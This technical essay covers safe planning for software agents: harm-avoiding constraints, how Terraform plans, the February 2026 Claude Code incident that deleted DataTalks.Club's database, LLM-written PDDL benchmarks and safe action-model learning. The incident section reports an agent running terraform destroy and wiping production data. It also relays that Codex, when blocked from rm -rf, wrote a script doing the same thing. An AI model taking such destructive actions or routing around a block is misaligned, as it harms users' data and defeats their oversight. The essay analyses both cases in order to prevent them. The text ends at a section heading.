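Even a sound planner with complete information can reach its goal in a harmful way. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) give the example of a softbot that has to bring disk use below 90% and deletes irreplaceable documents without backing them up. They proposed two kinds of constraint that a user could state once and that would then apply to every later goal.

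The constraint *dont-disturb*(C) requires every instance of condition C that is true in the initial state to remain true after each action in the plan. For example, if C is "file f is on tape or f still exists", the agent may delete a file only if a tape copy exists. The agent does not have to repair violations that existed before it started, so a plan with no actions satisfies every such constraint.

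Before adding an action to the plan, the planner works out when its effects would violate a constraint. Deleting *paper.tex* violates the one above if the file is not on tape. The planner then has four options:

1. Disavow: accept the effect if it was already true at the start. This does not apply, because *paper.tex* existed.
2. Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, make sure that the condition is false. This does not apply either, because the command always deletes the file.
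3. Evade: make the rest of the constraint true, here by copying the file to tape first.
4. Refuse: leave the action out and look for another way to free space.

If every plan that reaches the goal violates a constraint, the agent must refuse the user's request. Checking an action takes little computation, since the time per constraint grows with the number of the action's effects times the length of the constraint. But the planner may have to search much longer to find an acceptable plan.

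The same idea repairs two faults in the database example. Suppose the owner adds the constraint *dont-disturb*(*old-data* or *backup*). This rules out a plan that ends by dropping the backup, but allows the usual four-step plan, because *backup* is true when that plan deletes the old data. The constraint also helps if the domain model omits *backup* as a precondition of *delete-old*. The planner then finds that deleting the old data without a backup would violate the constraint, and evades the violation by adding the *back-up* step.

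The wording matters because the simpler constraint *dont-disturb*(*backup*) would allow the agent to drop the backup. The definition protects only conditions that were true at the start, and *backup* was false then.

The weaker constraint *restore*(C) allows temporary changes, but whatever was true in s₀ must be true again at the end, unless the goal requires otherwise. An agent that uncompresses old mail to search it would have to compress it again, and one that makes a private file readable to count its words would have to make it private again. A *dont-disturb* constraint takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over a *restore* constraint.

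To satisfy *restore* constraints, the planner first finds a plan for the goal and then adds clean-up steps. This can fail if the chosen plan makes a change that nothing can undo, even though another plan would have avoided it. Weld and Etzioni expect such cases to be rare in software because many commands have an inverse, such as compressing and uncompressing. They did not solve the problem of limiting an agent's resource use. In 1994, Etzioni and Weld said their safety proposals were not yet implemented.

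These constraints protect only what someone has thought to write down. Weld and Etzioni also defined them under the classical assumptions of complete information and no outside changes, which they named as the most important assumptions still to relax. The late order in the database example would still disappear, because *backup* remains true in the model. An agent with incomplete information can also remove files it has never seen by running a command such as `rm *`, which deletes every file that the pattern matches. To check the tape constraint, the agent would first have to list the directory and then find out whether each file is on tape.

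## Terraform and the deletion of the DataTalks.Club database

The softbot planner XII was sound only if all its information was correct. Terraform, a widely used program for managing cloud resources, depends on a similar assumption because it plans from a written record of what exists. In February 2026, the coding agent Claude Code ran Terraform with the wrong record. No command failed and the plan achieved its goal, but carrying it out deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data courses.

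### How Terraform plans

An engineer using Terraform writes text files, called the configuration, that describe the servers, networks and databases that should exist. Terraform also keeps a state file that links each resource in the configuration to a real object (HashiCorp, *State*). HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the example of a server called `foo` linked to the object with ID `i-abcd1234`. By default, Terraform stores the state file on the user's computer.

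According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan in three steps.

1. Refresh: it looks up the real objects it already has on record and updates the record.
2. Compare: it compares the updated record with the configuration.
3. Propose: it lists what to create, change or destroy so that the objects match the configuration.

The command `terraform apply` carries out the plan. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* explains that the command first locks the state file, then makes a plan and waits for the user to type "yes". It then executes the changes, in parallel where possible and in sequence where one resource depends on another. Finally, it records the results and releases the lock.

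The refresh covers only objects in the state file. If the file is empty, Terraform plans to create every resource in the configuration, as HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains. That is correct for a new project but wrong if the resources exist and only the file is missing. The command `terraform destroy` makes a plan to delete everything the state file lists.

Each part of a planning task has a rough counterpart in Terraform.

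| Planning task | Terraform | Where the correspondence fails |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The configuration | It covers only resources that Terraform manages. For `terraform destroy`, the goal is an empty state file |
| Initial state | The state file after the refresh | It omits every object that Terraform did not create or import |
| Domain model | Providers, the plugins that turn changes into requests to a cloud service | Some preconditions, such as a free name or spare capacity, come to light only when a request fails |
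| Plan | The list of proposed changes | The order is only partly fixed, and some values are unknown until execution |
| Plan validator | A person who reads the list | No separate program checks it against a domain model |

Terraform makes a plan by comparing two descriptions of the infrastructure and sorting the differences by dependency, rather than by searching as STRIPS does. The comparison and sorting take little computation. Refreshing the stored record takes longer, because each lookup takes hundreds of milliseconds and cloud services limit how many a user can make. HashiCorp reports that users with large systems therefore often turn the refresh off, and Terraform then relies on the stored record alone.

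Terraform makes a closed-world assumption when it plans to create whatever is missing from the state file. XII made this assumption about a directory only after listing all its files, whereas Terraform makes it without listing what is in the cloud account.

### Saved plans and locks

A user can also save a plan, review it and apply it later. Terraform then makes exactly the saved changes without asking again, but it first checks that the plan is not out of date. According to a reply in kansberry's forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, every state file has a lineage, which is an identifier that stays the same across versions, and a serial, which is a number that rises with each new version. The saved plan contains both values, and Terraform will not apply it unless both match the latest state file.

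This check compares two records without inspecting the cloud account. In one of HashiCorp's tutorials, the user saves a plan to upload a file to a storage bucket and then deletes the bucket outside Terraform. The state file has not changed, so the saved plan passes the check, but the upload fails because the bucket no longer exists. An execution monitor like PLANEX could have detected the missing bucket before the upload.

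The check can also reject a plan that would still work, because any change Terraform records raises the serial, even a change to a resource that the saved plan wouldn't change.

Locking prevents two Terraform runs from writing to the same state file at once. HashiCorp's *State Locking* notes that some storage systems for state files do not support it. Locking also does not stop a colleague from changing the same resources through the cloud provider's website or command-line tool.

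### The events of 26 February 2026

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. His course platform ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. He wanted to move the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Claude Code advised him to create a separate Terraform setup for it, but he added the site to the existing one to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

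1. At about 10 p.m., Grigorev began the work on a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform planned to create everything again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled a plan with a hundred new resources where he had expected five or six. He stopped the apply, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.
2. He told the agent to identify the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those.
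3. Meanwhile, he copied his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the new state file with the old one. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates individually and announced that it would use `terraform destroy` instead. Since Terraform had created the duplicates, this seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it continue.
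5. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the production database along with its network, server cluster and load balancers. The automatic snapshots, which were his backups, disappeared too.

Accounts differ on whether anyone reviewed a plan first. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, cites a lack of manual review. It also reports the data as lost, but Grigorev later recovered it. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev says he was still taking in the first plan when the agent began to apply it, because he had switched off permission requests. In his original post, he says he let the agent run both commands instead of going through the plan himself, and became suspicious when he saw the long list of resources.

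All of this concerns the first plan. For the deletion, his timeline mentions automatic approval, which skips the confirmation prompt. Neither of his accounts describes anyone reading a list of what the command would delete.

### Which assumptions failed

| Step | Assumption that failed | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First plan | The initial state is known | The state file was empty although the platform was running |
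| Cancelled apply | The plan runs to its end | Terraform had created only some of the duplicates |
| Unpacking the archive | The action has only the expected effects | It also changed what `terraform destroy` would delete |
| `terraform destroy` | The goal expresses what the user wants | "Everything in the state file" now included the production database |
| Loss of the snapshots | The domain model lists every effect | Deleting the database also deleted its backups |

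Fortune (2026) traces the incident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicate resources. Until the agent unpacked the archive, the state file listed only resources from the cancelled apply, so `terraform destroy` would have removed only duplicates. The restored file, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* calls outdated, still described the production system well enough for Terraform to find and delete it.

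The agent had changed its plan without checking what the new plan relied on. Deleting duplicates one at a time relied on a correct list of their IDs, while `terraform destroy` relied on the state file listing only duplicates. That was true when Grigorev cancelled the apply, but it stopped being true when the agent unpacked the archive. A monitor that tested this condition would have stopped the command, but a domain model of servers and databases would probably not include any facts about the state file.

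The softbot researchers had described a similar mistake, in which an agent asked to delete the file *core-dump* first gives another file that name. Here the agent changed which resources "everything in the state file" referred to, then deleted them.

The snapshots disappeared because the domain model was wrong. In the database example, *delete-old* makes only *old-data* false. Grigorev had expected his own system to work the same way and learned only afterwards that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes the associated backups. A constraint that *old-data* or *backup* must stay true would not have helped, because the planner would have wrongly calculated that *backup* stayed true.

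### Recovery and new safeguards

Grigorev could see in the AWS event log that a snapshot had existed at 2 a.m., but he could not open it. Around midnight he upgraded his support contract, which added about 10% to his cloud costs. AWS staff found a copy that did not appear in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows. The deletion had left Grigorev and his agent at a dead end, because recovery depended on an action that only AWS could take.

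Grigorev then made several changes:

- He moved the state file to shared cloud storage, so it no longer depends on one computer.
- He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS.
- He set up backups that Terraform does not manage.
- He automated a nightly test that builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query on it.
- He stopped letting agents run Terraform commands, and now reviews every plan and executes it himself.

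The nightly test is a sensing action that checks whether the backup exists and works, which he had previously taken for granted. By the time of the Rootly interview, he had also given the new website its own Terraform project, as Claude Code had suggested. He kept both projects in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed too much work for one person.

### Which checks would have caught it

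Reviewing the plan would probably have prevented the deletion. A destroy plan lists and counts every object it will delete, and the confirmation prompt includes a warning that there is no undo. But the duplicates came from the same configuration as the production system, so both could have had the same names in Terraform. Grigorev would have had to compare IDs, or notice that the list was too long for a cleanup he thought was finished.

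Comparing the state file with the cloud account would have exposed the first error immediately, because the file was empty and the account was not. The same comparison would have been less useful just before the deletion, because by then the file matched the production system and was missing only any duplicates that remained.

Comparing the destroy plan with the intended deletions would have worked better. The agent reported that it had already identified the duplicates, and Terraform can export a saved plan in a machine-readable form. A short program could have checked that every object in the plan was on the list of duplicates, and it would have rejected this plan because it included the production database. The check depends on the list being correct, so someone other than the agent should confirm the list.

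Terraform's staleness check would have helped only if the agent had saved a destroy plan before it unpacked the archive and replaced the state file. Terraform would then have refused to apply the plan, because the two state files had separate histories and therefore different lineages. A plan made after the replacement would have passed the check.

Deletion protection does not depend on the state file or on anyone reading a plan. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` setting causes an error if a plan would destroy the protected resource, as Agent Zone describes. Terraform then stops before deleting anything. The AWS setting takes effect only when the request to delete the database arrives, when the command may already have removed other parts of the system. With the AWS setting, the data would have survived, but the website could still have gone down.

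Grigorev points out that a person, or an agent with the same permissions, can switch off both protections from the command line. In the Rootly interview, he recounts a social media post about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A rule blocked it from running the deletion command `rm -rf`, so it wrote a Python script that did the same thing. He concludes that for anything serious, an agent should have no access to production.

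### Actions that take time

Creating a server or copying a database takes time, and some of its conditions may have to hold throughout. Fox and Long (2003), in *pddl2.1*, extended PDDL to describe such actions for the 2002 planning competition. Each condition of an action with a duration has one of three labels:

- *at start*: it must hold when the action begins;
- *over all*: it must hold throughout the time between start and end;
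- *at end*: it must hold when the action finishes.

An action's effects occur either at its start or at its end. In Fox and Long's example, a crane takes five time units to load cargo onto a truck. The truck must be at the loading place at the start and *over all*, which means throughout the action except at its two endpoints. The crane must be empty at the start, and the cargo is in the truck at the end. Because *over all* excludes the end, the truck may drive away at the exact moment when loading finishes. If the truck also had to be at the loading place at the end, it would have to leave later.

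In the database example, *copy* could be an action that takes an hour, requires *old-data* at the start and makes *new-copy* true at the end. To avoid losing orders placed during the copy, the modeller can add a fact *writes-stopped*, meaning that the website is not writing to the old server, and require it throughout the action (an "over all" condition). A validator can then check the plan against these conditions.

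1. Replace each action that has a duration with two instantaneous actions, one for its start and one for its end.
2. List all the times at which something in the plan happens.
3. Between every two neighbouring times during an action, insert a check of its *over all* conditions at the midpoint.
4. Validate the result like an ordinary plan.

Suppose the plan stops writes at 12:50, copies from 13:00 to 14:00, and allows writes again at 13:30. The validator checks *writes-stopped* at 13:15 and 13:45. The second check fails, so the validator rejects the plan. Checking at midpoints avoids testing a fact at the moment another action changes it, which Fox and Long's "no moving targets" rule forbids.

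One check per interval is enough because, in a model without continuously changing quantities, facts change only when an action starts or ends. If *writes-stopped* is true at 13:15, it is true for the whole interval. But PDDL2.1 cannot represent outside events. If a colleague turned writes on at 13:20 and off again at 13:25, an order could go missing even though the validator had accepted the plan.

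Protecting only the copy is not enough, because the order in the original example arrived at 14:02, after the copy had finished. An example from Fox and Long suggests a remedy. Someone in a dark basement has to pick up a coin while a match is burning. A pause in writes can work the same way, with *writes-stopped* becoming true when the pause starts and false when it ends. If both *copy* and *switch* require *writes-stopped*, and the plan contains only one pause, both must happen during that pause.

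### The gap between checking and acting

Including an *over all* condition in a model does not enforce it. Terraform's lock enforces one such condition, that no other Terraform run writes to the same state file during an apply. The lock did not protect Grigorev because deletions through the AWS command-line tool do not use it, and the agent replaced the state file by unpacking an archive.

HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* recommends that anyone who uses automatic approval make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside the Terraform workflow. This turns classical planning's assumption of no outside events into a rule for an organisation. When people share an account, the risk of violating that assumption grows with the time between check and action. Suppose colleagues change something the plan relies on once every eight hours on average, at random times. The probability of at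 least one such change within t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/8), which is about 2% for a ten-minute gap and 39% if a plan waits four hours for approval.

Making a fresh plan just before the apply shortens the gap, but the apply itself takes time. In one of HashiCorp's examples, deleting a server takes 40 seconds and creating its replacement takes 42, so the information from the refresh is more than a minute old by the end. A large plan can take much longer, and its last actions rely on the oldest information.

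More frequent checks by the agent can't completely close the gap between checking and acting. To close it, the system that carries out the action has to do the check as part of the same step. For example, a storage service could delete a file only if its version number is still the one the agent saw. Similarly, HashiCorp says its hosted service, HCP Terraform, rejects an uploaded state file unless its serial is higher than the stored file's. This check prevents one user from overwriting another's newer file, but it doesn't verify that the file matches the cloud account.

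### When an apply stops halfway

If a change fails during an apply, Terraform reports the error, records the changes it has made, unlocks the state file and exits. It does not automatically undo the completed changes, and HashiCorp warns that this may leave the infrastructure in an invalid state. Stopping a classical plan after its third action at least leaves the system in s₃, which the model describes. An action with a duration can also stop in the middle, and PDDL2.1 does not describe the resulting state. Fox and Long accept a plan only if it includes the end of every action it starts.

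The user normally fixes the problem and applies the configuration again. This is replanning from the current state, and it works if Terraform has recorded the completed changes correctly. A HashiCorp support article describes a run that deleted and recreated a resource but failed before uploading the final state file. The resource existed, but the stored state file no longer listed it.

The next plan would therefore propose creating the resource again. If its name has to be unique, the cloud service returns an error and the user can find out what happened. Otherwise, Terraform may create a duplicate, as it did on Grigorev's new computer. HashiCorp's solution is to import the existing resource into the state file and then make another plan, which should propose no changes.

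## Domain models written by language models or learned from traces

Grigorev learned only after the deletion that removing a managed database on AWS also removes its backups. A planner could have taken this into account only if its domain model had listed the effect. But an agent may use many tools for which nobody has written a domain model. A language model can write one from a description in ordinary language, or a program can learn one from records of earlier runs. A language model may leave out a precondition, so that a plan fails or does damage. The learning method described below can err only by adding unnecessary preconditions, as long as its assumptions hold.

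### A valid plan for the wrong task

Suppose a language model turns the shop owner's request into a planning task. It writes the four actions correctly but lists *new-copy* as true at the start, perhaps because the owner said the new server was "ready". The plan to back up, switch and delete the old data is then valid, and VAL accepts it. Running it would send customers to an empty server and delete the old data, leaving only the backup.

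VAL's verdict applies to the task in the file, so it gives the owner no assurance about the task they had in mind. A written task can pass or fail three different tests:

- Parsing: a program can read the file.
- Solvability: at least one plan reaches the written goal.
- Agreement: the file describes the intended task.

The faulty task above passes the first two tests and fails the third. Software can run the first two on any file, but the third tests agreement with a correct version, which is available for benchmarks but not for a new user request.

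Even with a correct version, comparing the text of the two files is not enough, because different files can describe the same task. In the database example, adding *backup* to the goal changes nothing. The deletion requires a backup and no action removes it, so every reachable goal state already contains *backup*. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) therefore first adds to each goal all the facts that are true in every reachable goal state. It then looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two tasks identical, and it proves that this method gives the right answer.

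The benchmark has three domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint tiles. The language models received the action rules and wrote only the objects, the initial state and the goal. Of the tasks that GPT-4o wrote in 2024, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were correct. The open model Gemma 2 27B had the best result, with 34.2% correct, after extra training on the benchmark's examples.

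Some of these errors were formal slips. The models often gave objects types, such as "block", although the supplied rules did not use types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* still cited the range from 24.8% to 34.2% in 2026 as evidence that specification is the bottleneck for verifying agents, although newer models score far higher on tasks like these.

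### Results from 2026 with the action rules supplied

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to three attempts to write each PDDL problem file from a description. After each attempt, programs checked whether the file parsed, whether it fitted the supplied action rules, and whether a planner could find a plan that VAL accepted. A language model acting as a critic then compared the file with the original description. If any check failed, the first model received the errors and revised its file.

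The table shows results for prompts without worked examples, with about 60 tasks per row and model. The last two rows cover tasks with durations or numerical quantities.

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium tasks: passed all checks | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Planetarium tasks: correct | 26.7% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Durations or numbers: passed all checks | 50.0% | 98.3% | 93.3% |
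| Durations or numbers: matched the reference file | 0% | 6.7% | 25.0% |

Most of the progress on Planetarium came from stronger models, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 already wrote 93.2% and 96.7% of the tasks correctly on their first attempt. The low figures in the last row are harder to interpret. Rosa and colleagues had no equivalence test for these domains, so they required each file to have the same facts and the same quantity to minimise or maximise as the reference file, ignoring object names. A file can fail that comparison and still be usable. But common faults included missing initial values and a missing or wrong quantity to optimise, and a planner can't detect that the user wanted to minimise a quantity if the file omits it.

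Repair can also make a correct file worse. On 60 tasks from three other domains, 66.7% of GPT-4.1-mini's files matched the reference before repair and 56.7% did afterward. The drop is probably due to the critic, the only check that uses the user's description. When Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 files by hand, they agreed with the critic on 13. It had rejected eight of the 17 faithful files and accepted three of the seven unfaithful ones.

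*Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models* (Saraiva and Kirste, 2026) describes a system that lets a language model build a planning task one piece at a time. Each tool call declares one or more objects, initial facts or goals. A planning library stores the unfinished task and rejects any call that mentions an undeclared object or gives a fact the wrong number of arguments. The model can then correct that piece without rewriting the rest of the task.

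Saraiva and Kirste tested this method on 2,550 tasks from Blocksworld, a logistics domain and the Rovers domain. Qwen 3.5 made errors in six tasks (0.24%) and GPT-OSS in 15 (0.59%). The library rejected 1,612 of 92,845 calls. When the same models wrote the whole file as text, their error rates were 7.06% and 5.53%. Saraiva and Kirste think the library's checks contributed to the improvement, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the different format.

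These tasks were easier to translate than most real requests because the action rules were again given and the descriptions, generated from templates, stated the situation and the goal explicitly. Most of the remaining errors were extra or missing initial facts. A library can't catch an error such as listing *new-copy* as true, because the fact is well formed and only a check of the shop's servers can show that it is false.

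### When the language model writes the action rules

An agent with an undocumented or badly documented tool also needs to find out the tool's rules. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2026) tested nine language models, mostly from 2025, on about 100 domains. The models received a plain-language description of each domain, including its facts and actions, and had to write the actions' preconditions and effects in PDDL. They could not try the actions out.

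Tantakoun and colleagues compared having a model write the whole domain at once with two stepwise methods. In one, the model writes a complete action at a time, and in the other, it writes each action's parameters, then its preconditions, then its effects. They scored preconditions and effects by F1, which combines the share of written conditions that are correct with the share of correct conditions that the model wrote. The figures are averages over all nine models, after up to three rounds of correcting errors found by a PDDL checker.

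| Method | Parsed at first attempt | Parsed after corrections | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole domain at once | 32.4% | 87.0% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| One action at a time | 64.9% | 93.3% | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| One part of an action at a time | 61.1% | 92.7% | 63.6% | 70.0% |

Domains that did not parse seem to count as zero in the F1 averages. Even without them, the stepwise methods score only about 69% on preconditions. All nine models are older than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so current models may do better. The text also often omits information the model needs. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that descriptions tend to state an action's effects and leave its preconditions implicit. For example, a manual on deleting a server may not mention that the server has to be stopped first.

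A missing precondition, such as *backup* for *delete-old*, is also the kind of error an execution monitor is least able to catch. F1 doesn't distinguish this error from an unnecessary precondition, which at worst makes the agent reject a good plan.

### Learning from successful runs

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, designed a learning method that makes only the second kind of error. They had in mind settings where a failed action is too costly to risk, so the program may not experiment. It receives only traces, which are records of successful runs. Each trace lists the complete state before and after every action. The program follows two rules:

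1. An action's learned preconditions are all the facts that had the same value before every observed use.
2. Its learned effects are all the changes observed between the state before the action and the state after it.

An action that occurs in no trace is left out of the learned model, so no plan can use it.

Suppose the program has two traces of the database move. In the first, an engineer backed up, copied, switched and then deleted the old data. In the second, the engineer copied, switched, backed up and then deleted. The table shows what the program learns about *switch*. Here, preconditions can also require a fact to be false.

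| Fact | Before *switch*, trace 1 | Before *switch*, trace 2 | Learned precondition | Real precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old-data | true | true | must be true | |
| backup | true | false | | |
| new-copy | true | true | must be true | must be true |
| service-old | true | true | must be true | must be true |
| service-new | false | false | must be false | |

From the first trace alone, the learner would also have included *backup* as a precondition. The second trace rules this out, because the switch worked without a backup. In both traces the switch made *service-new* true and *service-old* false, so the learned effects are correct.

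Two learned preconditions are unnecessary. Requiring *service-new* to be false does no harm, because in this example it is always false while *service-old* is true. Requiring *old-data*, however, can block a good plan. If the old server's disk fails after the copy, switching would still reach the goal, but the learned model requires *old-data*, which no action can make true again. The planner then finds no plan, and the website stays connected to the broken server.

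The learned model still rejects every bad plan. For instance, a plan that switches before copying is invalid because *new-copy* is a learned precondition of switching.

### Why the learned model is safe

Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if every action it permits in a state is really possible there and leads to exactly the state the model predicts. They prove that the two rules always produce a safe model, however few traces there are.

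1. A real precondition was true before every successful use, so rule 1 includes it. If all the learned preconditions hold, all the real ones hold too.
2. Every learned effect is a real effect, because the program observed the change and nothing except the action could have caused it.
3. The program can miss a real effect only if the fact already had its new value before every observed use. Rule 1 then makes that value a learned precondition. In any state where the learned model permits the action, the missed effect changes nothing.

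To illustrate the third step, suppose that *delete-old* also disconnects the website from the old server, making *service-old* false. In both traces, the switch had already made *service-old* false before the deletion. The program therefore misses this effect of *delete-old*, but it learns that *service-old* must be false before a deletion, so its predictions are still correct.

By induction over its actions, any plan valid in the learned model runs to its end in the real system and reaches the goal. An ordinary planner can therefore use the model without any information about how it was learned.

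"Safe" here means only that the plan works, not that it is harmless. If the engineer made a backup before every recorded deletion, the program learns *backup* as a precondition of *delete-old*. But real deletion commands usually run whether or not a backup exists, and a single trace of a successful deletion without one removes the precondition. The traces show which actions are possible, but the owner still has to state which ones are acceptable, for example with a constraint like *dont-disturb*(*old-data* or *backup*).

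### How many traces are enough

The number of traces affects only how many good plans the learned model rules out. The 2017 method learns each concrete action separately, such as moving a truck from A to B, so it needs more traces as the number of objects grows. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended it to actions with parameters, so observations of one truck moving apply to every truck.

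Their bound depends on k, the number of ways to fill a fact's parameters with an action's parameters, added up over all facts and actions. It is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2k ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

traces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model can then solve all but a fraction ε of new solvable tasks. The new tasks have to come from the same distribution as the tasks in the traces.

The proof relies on counting the possible models. For each of the k combinations, a precondition can require the fact to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, and an effect also has three options, so there are at most 3²ᵏ models. The program never returns a model that forbids an action that succeeded in one of the m traces. If a model would forbid some action in at least a fraction ε of all traces, the program can return it only if none of the m traces contradicts it, which has probability at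 most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm). Multiplying by the number of models shows that the probability of returning any such model is at most δ when m satisfies the bound.

The database example has five facts and four actions without parameters, so k = 20. For ε = δ = 5%, the bound is 939 traces. For a small delivery domain with k = 6, Juba and colleagues calculate 324 traces.

In practice, far fewer traces can be enough. In experiments on 12 competition domains, the program recovered each domain's exact rules from one or two traces. But a delivery trace may contain dozens of loading actions in different situations, whereas a database move contains one switch. The experiments also stopped when the learned model matched the real one, and nobody can make that comparison for a tool whose rules are unknown.

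The tasks the learned model can't solve may be the ones that matter most. If disks fail in 1% of database moves, a model that can't handle disk failures still meets the 5% target. Emergencies are rare, so few traces include them.

The 2021 result also assumes that an action's parameters always stand for different objects. Suppose a tool call in a trace uses the same directory as source and target, and the directory is locked afterwards. The trace doesn't show whether the tool locks the source, the target or both. An extended version of the method handles such traces by permitting the action only when its result is certain. This can make the learned model exponentially larger.

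### Sound and complete models

A program that also learns from failed actions can find out more. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, describe a method that keeps track of every set of rules that fits the records. From these it builds two models:

- The sound model permits an action only if all the remaining sets of rules agree that it is possible and on what it does. This is the safe model described above.
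- The complete model permits everything that at least one remaining set of rules permits.

A plan in the sound model is certain to work, so an agent can execute it. A plan in the complete model may fail, but if that model has no plan, the real system has none either, and the agent can give up. If only the complete model has a plan, the records don't show whether it will work, and the agent can ask an engineer or test the doubtful action on a copy of the system.

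After the two successful traces, the complete model has no preconditions for *switch*, because no attempt has failed yet. Suppose the agent then makes a backup and tries to switch without copying, and the switch fails. Only *new-copy* was unmet among the four learned preconditions in the sound model, so it must be a real precondition. Suppose a second attempt fails because the website has already switched. *Service-old* is then false and *service-new* is true, so at least one of the two corresponding preconditions is real, but the failure doesn't show which. The complete model therefore permits a switch if *new-copy* is true and either *service-old* is true or *service-new* is false.

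It is still unknown whether switching requires *old-data*. The sound model includes this requirement and the complete model doesn't, so only the complete model allows switching after the disk failure. One attempt to switch in that situation would show whether the requirement is real.

The complete model also has to allow several outcomes for one action. Because *old-data* was true after both recorded switches, the records don't rule out that switching makes it true. The complete model includes this possibility, which makes it too optimistic about what a switch can achieve.

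Aineto and Scala tested both models on four competition domains, using F1 to measure how well each distinguished possible from impossible actions. The complete model generally did better when there were few records, and the sound model did better once there were more. The better model overall depended on the domain and on the share of failures in the records. The program produced these failures by trying random actions, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a shop's database.

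### Testing the assumptions on software tools

The learned preconditions and effects of a single software tool form a tool contract, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. Engineers can also write and check such contracts by hand. The safety theorem applies to a learned contract only if several assumptions hold. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games or for warehouses with reliable sensors, but software tools meet them less often.

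The traces have to record every fact that matters, because a program can't learn a precondition or an effect about something its vocabulary doesn't include. In the DataTalks.Club case, a trace of an earlier deletion would have revealed the loss of the backups only if it had recorded whether they existed.

The observations must also be correct. Suppose a faulty log entry lists *new-copy* as false before a successful switch. The program then removes *new-copy* from the preconditions, and later correct records never restore it. If 0.1% of the entries for this fact have this error, the chance of at least one in 939 traces is about 61%. Collecting more traces makes the learned model less cautious but this failure more likely. Juba and colleagues expect that a modified method could tolerate random errors at known rates, though its guarantee would hold only with high probability.

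Actions must also have a single outcome. Traces that contain only successes don't show that a copy sometimes times out, so in the learned model it always works. If outcomes are random and the observations contain errors at unknown rates that differ between facts, learning a safe model appears to be impossible in general.

Finally, the tool has to keep working as it did in the traces. If *switch* calls a hosting company's programming interface (API) and the two traces come from version 1, the tool may no longer work the same way after the company releases version 2.

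| Change in version 2 | Result for the learned model |
|---|---|
| A precondition disappears | Still safe, but more cautious than necessary |
| *switch* now requires *old-data* | Still safe, because both traces happened to meet this condition |
| *switch* now requires *backup* | Permits a call that fails |
| *switch* now also erases the old data | Predicts the wrong state, and no error message appears |
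| *switch* now requires a new kind of access token | Permits a call that fails, and no fact describes the reason |

In the third row, a model learned from the first trace alone would still have been safe, because it required a backup. Adding the second trace made the model more useful for version 1 but removed its protection against this change. The fourth row is the most dangerous, because a plan that switches first and backs up afterwards, as in the second trace, would have nothing left to back up.

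One remedy is to record the version as a fact. The fact *version-1* is true in every old trace, so it becomes a precondition of every action in the learned model. Once version 2 is in use, no action's preconditions are met, and the agent stops before it can do any harm.

This protection can disappear after one new trace. Suppose an engineer backs up and switches successfully under version 2. *version-1* is no longer true before every recorded switch, so the program drops it from the preconditions. It had already dropped *backup* because of the second old trace. The learned model now permits switching under version 2 without a backup, but that switch fails. The safety theorem assumes that preconditions are a list of facts that must all be true, but the real rule for both versions is "*version-1* or *backup*".

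Juba and colleagues explain how to extend the method to rules of this form. The program starts with every pair of facts joined by "or" as a possible precondition and removes the pairs that fail in some trace. The pair "*version-1* or *backup*" was true before all three switches, so it would remain. The extended method needs more traces. A simpler approach is to treat the call under version 2 as a new action and learn it only from new traces, but someone then has to make the first calls without a learned contract, preferably in a test account. Neither approach helps if the company changes the API's behaviour without changing the version number.

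The method of Aineto and Scala can detect some unannounced changes after the fact. If a switch fails even though all the preconditions in the sound model hold, no set of rules fits all the records any longer. The program can then report that either the records contain errors or the action doesn't have the assumed form, and the agent should stop relying on that contract. The same happens if the agent checks *old-data* after a switch and finds that the data was erased, but that is too late to prevent the loss.

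## The same models planning offline and acting online

A tool contract learned from old traces can become false when the tool changes, and an agent can notice this only by checking the system during execution. Programmers built such checks into PLANEX and the softbots, but an LLM agent usually decides for itself whether to inspect the state and how to interpret the result. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested the same language models both ways and found that every model did worse when acting step by step, able to inspect the state at any time, than when planning everything in advance.

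### Two versions of each task

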